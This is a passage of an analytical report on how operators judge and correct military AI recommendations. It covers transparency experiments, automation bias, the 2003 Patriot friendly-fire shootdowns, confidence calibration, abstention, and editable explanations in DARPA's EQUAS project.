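The suspicious student caught two of the agent's three errors but also overruled two good plans, and so was no more accurate than the student who never looked. The last two students have the same accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show that one let two bad plans through and the other only one. If rejecting a good plan wastes ten minutes and accepting a bad one loses a boat and its crew, the student who checks each plan is a much better operator.

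In both IMPACT experiments, the two rates rose together, so the fuller displays did more than make students more willing to accept the agent's recommendations. That is encouraging, and stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy alone would be. But it doesn't show whether the students beat the always-accept rule, or by how much, so any such trial should report the always-accept score beside the score for each display.

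The task was also easier than real planning in one respect. Plan B was the better choice whenever plan A was wrong, so a student who found a fault in plan A knew to choose plan B. A real staff that finds a fault in a plan still has to come up with a good one. Chan objects that students could neither change a plan nor reject both, and may sometimes have picked the one they disliked less.

### When one more detail made people careless

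The US Army ran related experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helped an operator guide a three-vehicle convoy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing the agent's reasoning would reduce complacency, the habit of accepting its suggestions without checking them.

In their first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the alternative that RoboLeader suggested. One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another group also got the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third group got the reason and the age of the report behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

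Participants who saw only the reason were less complacent and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, and they reported no more workload. Participants who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The phrase "1 hour" could confuse someone in a hurry, since it might mean that the report is an hour old, that the fog is an hour away or that the fog will last an hour.

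Designers still shouldn't hide the age of information, because an old report is a very good reason to doubt a recommendation, and anyone asking "When can I trust you?" would want to know about it. The experiment did not test the wording "Reported one hour ago", which might have worked.

The two careless groups also reported more trust in the agent than the group that did well. The IMPACT researchers listed higher trust as a benefit of their displays, and decisions improved in their study too. But RoboLeader shows that trust can rise while decisions get worse, so a trust questionnaire can't replace counting how often people accept the agent's wrong recommendations.

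In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency overall. Differences between participants mattered more. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency did worse than the others when given reasons, but equally well without them. Perhaps people who would rather not check a recommendation treat a stated reason as an excuse not to. In practice, then, reasons are most useful to an operator who has little other information about the choice.

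### Uncertainty and confidence

Showing uncertainty seems to increase trust less than showing reasons and forecasts does. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that trust rose with transparency in two studies but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty.

In the Autonomous Squad Member project, the agent was a simulated robot mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants had to watch for threats while keeping track of what the robot was doing. They understood its reasoning better when the display showed reasons and forecasts than when it showed reasons alone. Perhaps a robot's detour is easier to understand if one can also see that the direct route would drain its battery. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve understanding further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly.

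Those participants only had to understand the robot, whereas the IMPACT students had to decide whether to follow the agent's advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, an earlier paper on the IMPACT interface, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) found that operators performed better when the display included uncertainty, even though they seemed to find it less usable. As with the Navy's second prototype, users' preferences were a poor guide to their performance.

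The kind of uncertainty matters too. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about the environment, such as not knowing how fog will affect a vehicle's speed, from the system's confidence in its own advice. The study tested the effect of showing the system's confidence to 131 Australian students, who each completed 200 missions. About half of the students were told with every recommendation whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in it.

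The note had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, but students did use it. When the system was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide. The note changed how willing they were to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The paper cites a 2006 study of in-flight icing that found the same problem among pilots. Confidence information updated for each case made them less prone to automation bias, but many chose to always disagree when confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

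An operator can look into a note about fog, for example by checking the latest weather report, but "somewhat confident" gives them nothing specific to check. This may be why information about uncertainty helped the IMPACT students but not the Australian students, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

### From routes to targets

The IMPACT and RoboLeader agents planned movements. Chan proposed trying the SAT model on identifying targets at sea, because researchers had paid little attention to the people who monitor and interpret unmanned vehicles' sensor data. This task is closer to that of the Navy officers judging an unknown aircraft. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse than in planning movements, since misidentifying a fishing boat could lead to an attack on it, whereas a convoy can often turn back from a foggy route.

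The closest earlier evidence that Chan discusses is a 2014 experiment by Helldin on automated target classification. It compared operators working without an agent, with the agent's proposed classification, and with both the classification and the reasoning behind it. Operators performed better when they saw the reasoning, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. That display also contained much more information than the others, so the extra time may be due as much to reading as to the difficulty of weighing reasons. Participants thought more training would make them faster.

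This result is less encouraging than Mercado's, in which decisions improved without taking more time or effort. Chan warns that when accuracy and decision time rise together, researchers need to check whether people are just trading speed for accuracy. They could do this by imposing a deadline and seeing whether the explanation still improves accuracy.

### Later tests, and a more reliable agent

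*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but additional information sometimes made it worse, and the fullest display did not always produce the best outcome. The studies were not very independent, since Jessie Chen was an author of at least three of them.

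Australian researchers have since run a series of experiments with a similar task. An automated adviser recommends one of two vehicles as plan A, and the participant has up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose plan B. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect them, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. In the 2024 study, always accepting plan A would have been right 75% of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that students with the fuller display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less workload. These results support Mercado's finding and go further on speed.

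The same paper cites less favourable results. In two earlier experiments by members of the group, greater transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but the improvement came more from accepting good plans than from catching bad ones. It also made them more inclined to agree, which moved them towards the "mostly agrees" row of the table. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, people given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling them from right ones.

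In the most recent test, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants in two studies had a plain display, a full one, or a choice between them on each mission. The full display sped up decisions, but neither it nor the choice made them more accurate. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of all their work with this task, the full display did improve accuracy, so the benefit is probably real but too small to show up in every study.

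When participants could choose, they asked for the full display on 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the researchers raised the stakes. This is a problem for any interface that shows its explanation only on request, because the most dangerous recommendation may be one that looks easy, and these results suggest that people won't necessarily open the explanation just because a mistake would be serious.

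Most of these participants were students who faced no real consequences, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to trained personnel. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from professionals, 34 nautical navigators who interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The related thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. However, interpreting a display is only part of deciding whether to overrule the system.

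It also matters whether the agent proposes an action or takes it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on industrial plant control. Transparency helped when the automation worked on individual components, but not when it took over whole procedures. The IMPACT agent waited for a person to choose, so the IMPACT results may not apply to an agent that acts unless somebody stops it.

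Another limit is the agent's fixed error rate. The IMPACT agent was wrong in three of every eight missions. This made it convenient to study, because each student met nine errors in 24 missions, but armed forces are unlikely to want an agent that errs so often. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied the reliability and told participants what it was before each block of missions. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display helped people catch errors when the adviser was less reliable. When the adviser was highly reliable, they still tended to accept its wrong advice, possibly because they no longer examined the explanation closely enough.

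This suggests that the IMPACT results may be too optimistic for a reliable agent. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an operator who accepts every plan is also right 95% of the time, and an explanation can improve on that only when the agent is wrong. By the time an error occurs, the operator has probably seen a long run of sound plans with sensible reasons. To test whether the explanation still works, researchers would have to insert a rare error, without warning, after many correct recommendations and count how many operators notice it.

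## Knowing when a system fails: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In spring 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system encountered two rare errors of this kind within two weeks. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and several missile launchers. In 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

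The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success. It also judged that Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy seemed a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Both judgements are reasonable, because the designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, while the crews worked under skies full of friendly aircraft. By 2003 there were some good answers to the question of when Patriot fails, but few had reached the operators at the consoles.

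### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened next. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

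US investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and in line with procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's board of inquiry looked for other causes and first examined how the system classified targets. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. This made the criteria so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

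The crew's screen showed a missile symbol and a failed identification check. The missing reply that caused the failed check was also one of the criteria for the symbol, so anyone who treated the check as a separate reason to fire was counting the same evidence twice.

The missing reply was also weak evidence. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send only the encrypted query, Mode 4, because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A power failure might have disabled both modes, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft. Still, a crew who knew that the battery could not check Mode 1 would have had a reason to doubt what the missing Mode 4 reply meant.

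The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats but not how to identify false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had given them no reason to expect this.

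### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units stayed in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of its operators.

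On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The launchers had been kept off ready status to prevent another mistaken launch. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring them to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready amounted to ordering it to fire. A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier.

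Published accounts disagree about what the system had detected. Hawley writes that it was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference involving radars. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker searched for one and found the F/A-18. But CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, describes a real track with the wrong label. An early-warning aircraft had tracked White's jet and reported it as friendly. Patriot had its own track of the jet, labelled unknown. It did not match the two tracks, and then misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile heading for the defended area. The operator did not examine the track before giving the order.

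US Central Command's summary is closer to CNA's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The summary did not explain how they mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

If Hawley is right, the director needed a warning that interference can produce a convincing but false missile track, whereas if CNA is right, the display should have shown that another sensor had a friendly aircraft in the same place. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, so the disagreement may never be settled. On either account, the agreement between batteries deserved less weight than it got, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make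 the same mistake.

### Which warning would have helped

The weaknesses were known before 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", since it had shown up in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley recalls reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, caused by misclassifications in automatic mode, and of similar incidents in later tests. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about over-reliance on the system, and one of the investigators told him in 2004 that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

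Some crews also found out during the war. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, as saying that operators saw spurious targets identified as incoming ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real. The Register (2004) quotes an account in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted "Don't shoot!" Crews cannot rely on a technician being there to warn them.

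The table gives invented examples of what a display could have shown.

| Type of warning | For the Tornado | For the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Known false-alarm condition | "Descending aircraft can match this missile profile" | "Radar interference can create false missile tracks" |
| Failed or incomplete identification check | "No Mode 4 reply; Mode 1 not available" | "Track not matched with other sensors; friendly aircraft reported nearby" |
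| Conditions unlike those tested | "No direct link to headquarters; heavy friendly traffic" | "Heavy friendly traffic; automatic mode with launchers on standby" |

For the Tornado, the identification warning would probably have been the most useful of the three. It concerned this particular track, and the Patriot crew could have read it in a second or two. It also needed no advanced AI, since a battery's equipment can presumably detect that its own codes are missing. Combined with the false-alarm warning, it would have given the crew a reason to wait for part of the minute they had. Waiting was risky because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar and perhaps killed them, so a general instruction to be careful would not have been enough.

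The warning about unfamiliar conditions would have been true for the whole war, so it could not have distinguished the Tornado alarm from any other. It would have been more useful to the planners who decided how to deploy the batteries, because planners have hours to act on such a warning and an operator may have less than a minute. CNA lists several decisions made well before the launch that, had they been different, could have protected the F/A-18. Planners placed Patriot in that area without setting up return corridors, which are routes reserved for friendly aircraft flying back to base, and training did not emphasise matching Patriot's tracks with other information.

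### How many alarms are right

A system's accuracy figure does not show how often its alarms are right, because that also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. A hypothetical classifier, for example, might catch 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flag 1% of friendly ones. The table shows its results for 100,000 tracks in two different skies.

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
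|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 999 | about 9% |
| 100 | 9,500 | 900 | about 91% |

With 1 hostile track in 1,000, the classifier labels 99% of all tracks correctly, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false. The classifier is the same in each row, but here there are so many friendly tracks that the 1% mislabeled as hostile far outnumber the tracks that are hostile.

The imbalance was even greater in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements, and put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly to one enemy. At that ratio, only about 2% of the invented classifier's alarms would be right. For 90% to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one friendly track in 38,000.

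Patriot did far better than the invented classifier, with two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000. But of its eleven engagements, nine were correct and two were wrong, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. These figures are rough, because many flights never came near a battery and the count leaves out false alarms on which crews held their fire. They still show that a system can misidentify a tiny share of friendly aircraft even when a large share of its engagements are mistakes.

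The same arithmetic applies to IFF. A missile never replies. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 also fails to reply. A missing reply then cuts the odds against a missile by a factor of 20, from 4,000 to 1 to 200 to 1. The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile, and Patriot's flight-profile criteria were very broad.

### Calibration

A system can state its confidence in each classification, and a crew can use the figure only if it is calibrated. Of all the tracks that a calibrated system labels hostile with 90% confidence, about 90% turn out to be hostile. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Testers sort a set of predictions into groups with similar confidence, and in each group compare the average confidence with the share that were right:

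expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions. In 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it is right 90% of the time. In the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and it is right 60% of the time. On average, its stated confidence is off by 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

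A system can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a program that labels every track friendly with 99.9% confidence has a calibration error of zero but misses every hostile track. A system that is overconfident near an air corridor and underconfident over open sea can also look well calibrated on average. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showed that trivial recalibration methods can appear to match the best ones if researchers report only calibration error and accuracy.

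Calibration also depends on where the testers got their data. If they tune the invented classifier on an exercise in which 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, it will correctly show 91% confidence in its alarms. If only 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, it will still show 91%, but the true figure will be 9%. Anyone who knows the new proportion can easily correct this. An alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 95, so odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999. In a war, though, nobody knows the proportion exactly, and it can change within minutes when a missile attack begins.

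*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that rescaling their scores with a single number corrected much of the error. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration got worse as test data became less like the training data, even with this rescaling. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better, but calibration still got worse. A confidence figure therefore tends to be least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when a crew most needs it.

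### Declining to answer

A system can withhold a label when its confidence is below a threshold and leave the track to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective classification. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 tracks wrong, and 32 of those errors are among the 100 tracks on which it is least confident. If it leaves those 100 to a person, it makes 18 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2%.

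The threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a track is hostile, firing makes sense when

*p* > cost of shooting a friend / (cost of shooting a friend + cost of missing an enemy)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%. The formula makes this value judgement explicit, and commanders should make it before the battle. The formula works only with calibrated probabilities. The invented classifier's alarm passes both thresholds if its probability is taken to be 91%, but the true probability is 9%, which is below both.

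Abstention doesn't help when a system is confidently wrong. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a rule about doubtful cases would probably not have applied to it. Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can improve accuracy overall while lowering it for particular groups. In air defence, such a group might be a type of aircraft that the system often misidentifies with high confidence. Abstention also passes the hardest tracks to a crew that may have only a minute to choose whether to fire or hold fire.

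Newer AI models still have this problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should have declined, such as those with missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. The test used text questions rather than radar tracks, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better at declining when it should.

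### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, compares each new input with the training data and raises a warning if it is too different. A simple detector measures the distance between a new track and the nearest known examples, and its designers have to choose a cut-off. If 5% of ordinary tracks exceed it, 41,000 flights would produce about 2,000 needless warnings, and crews would soon learn to ignore them. A higher cut-off would miss more of the unusual tracks.

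Many detectors rely on the classifier's own confidence or internal features. Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this cannot work reliably. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains one of those features. They see no simple fix, because a model trained only to choose between known categories has not learned what lies outside them.

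A detector that checked only the Tornado's track would have found nothing unusual, because the flight path was well within what Patriot's programmers expected of a missile. The unusual conditions were the battery's isolation from headquarters, the missing codes and the thousands of friendly flights. A useful detector would also have to monitor the system's own condition and the surrounding traffic.

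DARPA took up this wider problem in 2019 with its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which aimed for systems that could assess how well they would perform a task under particular conditions and tell their human partners in terms they could understand. A robot vehicle might report, for example, that it had little experience of driving in heavy rain. This is close to the question "When can I trust you?" from DARPA's earlier list. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) describes one way to make such an assessment. A learned model of the world simulates many possible runs of the task, and the share that succeed becomes the estimate of competence.

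A commander could get this estimate before the mission, while there is time to change the plan, which is an advantage over a confidence score. But the estimate is itself a prediction by a learned model. If nobody has included a broken transponder in the simulation, none of the runs will contain one, and the system will overestimate its competence for the same reason its designers did.

### A statement of operating limits

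The least technical way to explain when a system may fail is a short list of its operating limits, the conditions in which it failed, and the conditions testers never tried. This list does not depend on any model's estimate of its own ability. For Patriot in 2003, it might have included warnings that a missing Mode 4 reply was poor evidence of an enemy, that interference could create false missile tracks, and that descending aircraft could fit the missile criteria.

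*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, calls for certifying autonomous weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress share evidence about where a system can be trusted and in what conditions it will most likely fail. The Pentagon would then have this evidence while it could still decline to buy the system. The timing matters if the faults come from how armed forces develop and buy software, as *Machine Failing* (2024) argues from four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns.

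A certificate can still fail the crew if testers overlook conditions that matter, or if software updates or a new theatre of war make their results obsolete. The findings also have to get from the test report to the console, and in 2003 that step failed. Knowing that a system has been tested can also make people trust it in conditions that the tests did not cover, much as the West Point cadets followed advice more readily when told that its source had been extensively tested. A list on paper therefore needs an on-screen check of whether the listed conditions are present. This is simple for "Mode 1 codes not loaded", but checking for "enemy behaving in an unexpected way" again depends on detectors that raise false alarms.

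### Wood's case for prediction

Wood puts prediction ahead of explanation because crews who knew a system's limits well enough might not need explanations of its decisions. He grants that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous system or a soldier will do, because nobody can foresee every situation they will meet. The important thing is that a person can predict what the system will do in a given situation.

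Wood thinks familiarity is better than explanation for knowing when a system will fail. He can tell apart six ways his dog Buddy sniffs, and knows which one means Buddy has found food and needs to be on the leash. He could describe all six to a stranger, but the stranger would not know what "faster and more frantic" looks like without having seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist may know more than a handler about why dogs act as they do and still be worse at predicting the handler's dog. Wood therefore wants handlers who train with one AI system and learn when it misbehaves.

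Wood also objects to explanations in combat on practical grounds, because a complete one takes too long to read and shortening it may remove the factor that caused the error. He cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of an image classifier whose heatmaps highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute.

The Patriot cases support much of this. The crew who shot down the Tornado lacked practice with false alarms more than they lacked theory. Hawley similarly concludes from his own experience that crews must learn when they can trust the system and when it needs more scrutiny. He also thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

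But operators can't learn from experience to recognize failures they rarely see. Suppose a crew has watched Patriot handle 500 friendly aircraft without a false alarm. They can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.6%. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy one, a rate just under that would mean more than 20 false alarms for every real one. A dog handler sees a dog sniff thousands of times and misbehave often enough to learn the signs, but hardly any Patriot operators had seen the system mistake a Tornado for a missile.

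Prediction from experience is also weakest in new conditions, such as the failing receiver on the invented warship. Wood replies that a good handler recognises when a situation is likely to cause trouble. That works if the situation looks strange to the handler, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw an ordinary missile symbol and an ordinary failed query. They might have been suspicious if the system had shown its reason, which was that it had matched a broad flight profile and received no transponder reply. Wood is right that such a reason can mislead someone who doesn't know the system, but it would have given a crew who had practised with false alarms a clue that experience alone could not supply.

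After 2003 the Army moved some way in this direction. Hawley reports that its instructors now include incidents like those in Iraq in training, and teach trainees to query the system to check its classifications. Yet operators still made similar mistakes in tests of later software, especially in unscripted situations they had not trained for. Hawley partly blames the Army's personnel system, which moves operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Wood's dedicated handlers would need to stay with their system much longer.

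## Correcting a recommendation: helicopter landing zones and editable explanations

Training helps an operator notice a wrong recommendation, but somebody still has to correct the error in the system. A Patriot crew that doubted a missile symbol could hold its fire but presumably could not change the criteria that produced the symbol. The answer to "How do I correct an error?" therefore depends on where the error is and who is asking.

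Choosing where to land a helicopter is a good example of the differences, because planners usually have time to do more than accept or refuse a recommendation. Suppose a planning tool scores possible landing zones and recommends one that the planner believes is on a steep hillside.

### Five kinds of correction

The planner can overrule the tool and choose another zone. If the tool is using an old elevation map, the planner can fix the input. The planner can also add a constraint, such as a maximum slope, or change the weights so that slope counts for more and distance for less. If the tool regularly misjudges slopes under trees, somebody has to change the model that estimates them.

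The table suggests who might make each correction and what they would need to test afterwards.

| Correction | Who may do it | How fast | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule the output | The person who answers for the decision | Seconds | Nothing in the software, but record the reason in case there is a fault behind it |
| Fix a wrong input | A planner with a better source, and ideally a second person to confirm it | Minutes | Every recommendation that used the same input |
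| Add a constraint | Planning staff, within the commander's guidance | Minutes | Whether any good options remain, and whether the new rule conflicts with older ones |
| Change a weight | The planner for one mission; whoever sets planning standards for the default | Seconds for one mission, days for the default | The ranking of all options, and past cases if the default changes |
| Change the model | Developers, with approval from whoever accepted the system into service | Weeks or months | The full set of test cases, and the operating limits |

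The time a correction takes is a poor guide to how much it changes. Moving a slider takes no longer than overruling one of the tool's decisions, but it may reorder every zone on the map. An interface could show the effect of a correction before the planner confirms it, with a line such as "this changes the ranking of 14 zones".

Changing the model needs the most caution. In slides from 2021, Matt Turek of DARPA shows a notional timeline in which a system goes through verification, validation and acceptance testing before it becomes operational. If developers retrain the model afterwards, the new version will not have been through those tests.

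Constraints are easier to manage because the user can take them back. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool in which users refine an explanation by adding and retracting constraints. The tool evaluates each revised query from scratch, which takes longer but avoids carrying an old result into the new answer.

### Testing how much control planners need

In a hypothetical trial, researchers could test the tool with four levels of interface to find out how much control planners need. The levels would range from a map showing only coloured areas to full control of every factor behind the recommendation.

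Suppose eight people take part, and the fourth level produces the most correct choices, but the third is only 7 percentage points behind.

The trial would be too small to show that the third level is the best compromise, although it comes close to the fourth without requiring users to manage every factor. If all eight people used each level, each person would contribute 12.5 percentage points to the average, so one person's bad run could account for the whole gap between the two levels.

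A larger sample wouldn't help if the lower levels also withheld data that users needed to choose correctly. Someone who did better at the fourth level might have benefited from the controls, from a clearer view of the tool's reasoning, or from facts missing at the lower levels. To measure the value of the explanation, the researchers would have to give everyone the same terrain and mission data and vary only what the interface showed about how the tool used that data.

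The number of correct choices also doesn't show whether a planner found a faulty input or adjusted the controls until the map looked right.

### A wrong slope and the right zone

An invented example shows why that distinction matters. The tool scores each zone from 0 to 1 for distance and for slope, with higher scores for closer and flatter zones. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Zone A scores 0.9 for distance and 0.4 for slope, and zone B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

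With a weight of 0.7 on distance and 0.3 on slope, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and B gets 0.59, so the tool recommends A. With the weights reversed, B wins 0.71 to 0.55. They tie at 0.65 when the weights are equal. A planner who asks "Why not something else?" could therefore get the short, exact answer that B ranks first when slope has more than half the weight.

Suppose the unit gives slope a weight of 0.7, because helicopters can roll over on steep ground, and the tool recommends B. The planner has a recent photograph showing that B is steep, so the elevation data is wrong and B's slope score should be 0.2. The planner shifts weight from slope to distance until A ranks first, and the helicopter lands safely at A.

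Zone A was the right choice, but the wrong reading is still in the system. If the new weights stay, they will also affect other missions. The table adds two zones, C and D, from the next mission.

| Zone | Distance score | Slope score | Total with 0.7 on slope | Total with 0.7 on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| B, as recorded | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| B, with the right slope | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
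| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

If the planner had corrected the slope reading, zone A would have ranked first under the unit's weights, by 0.55 to 0.29. On the next mission, the unit's weights would have put the flat zone D far ahead of the steep zone C, but with the planner's weights the tool recommends C.

A constraint excluding every zone with a slope score below 0.3 would have ruled out C under any weights, but it would have let B through because it would have used the same incorrect reading of 0.8.

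The tool could reduce this risk by showing each reading's source and date, and by asking planners who are about to move the slider whether the priority or the reading is wrong. Planners would also need to find the faulty step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested this with language models' written reasoning. People identified where an error began more accurately with an interactive graph than with the other formats, and the differences in speed were not significant.

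Another drawback of the sliders is that the two weights must add up to 1, so a planner who only wants distance to count more also makes slope count less. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied interactive explanations of image-recognition models and found that interactivity gave users more control but also created new difficulties. They recommend, among other things, controls that work independently of one another.

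### EQUAS: editing the explanation

In the landing-zone example, the explanation and the controls are the same thing, because the weights shown on screen are the ones the tool uses. A neural network has no such list of weights for a user to adjust. The EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System) project tried to give people something similar for neural networks.

Raytheon BBN Technologies, a US defence research company, led the project under DARPA's explainable AI programme. The project's original aim was more modest. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Raytheon BBN to Develop AI Neural Network Under DARPA Program* (2018), users would examine the system's recommendations, see why it had chosen an answer over the alternatives, and have enough information to feel comfortable with it.

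The team's early systems answered questions about pictures and explained the answers with static heatmaps, sentences and lists of features. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why the team moved on from static explanations. First, they helped people estimate how competent the system was, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right. In one experiment, the team wrote a short guide to the system's strengths and weaknesses, which warned, for example, that it was almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. People with the guide predicted its successes 63.9% of the time, against 61.4% for people without it. Second, many other teams in the programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations.

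The team's new idea was to let the user edit an explanation and have the system act on the edit. Their test case was a new type of aircraft with only one picture available. The system trained a simple classifier on that picture and showed the user five features it had picked out. The user chose one that should count against the new type, and the system gave that feature the most negative weight in the classifier. Of the five corrections, this was a change to the weight of a factor.

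Crowdworkers chose the right feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So they did know something useful. But the classifier hardly improved, because their wrong choices damaged it. The team measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the system's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real targets it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

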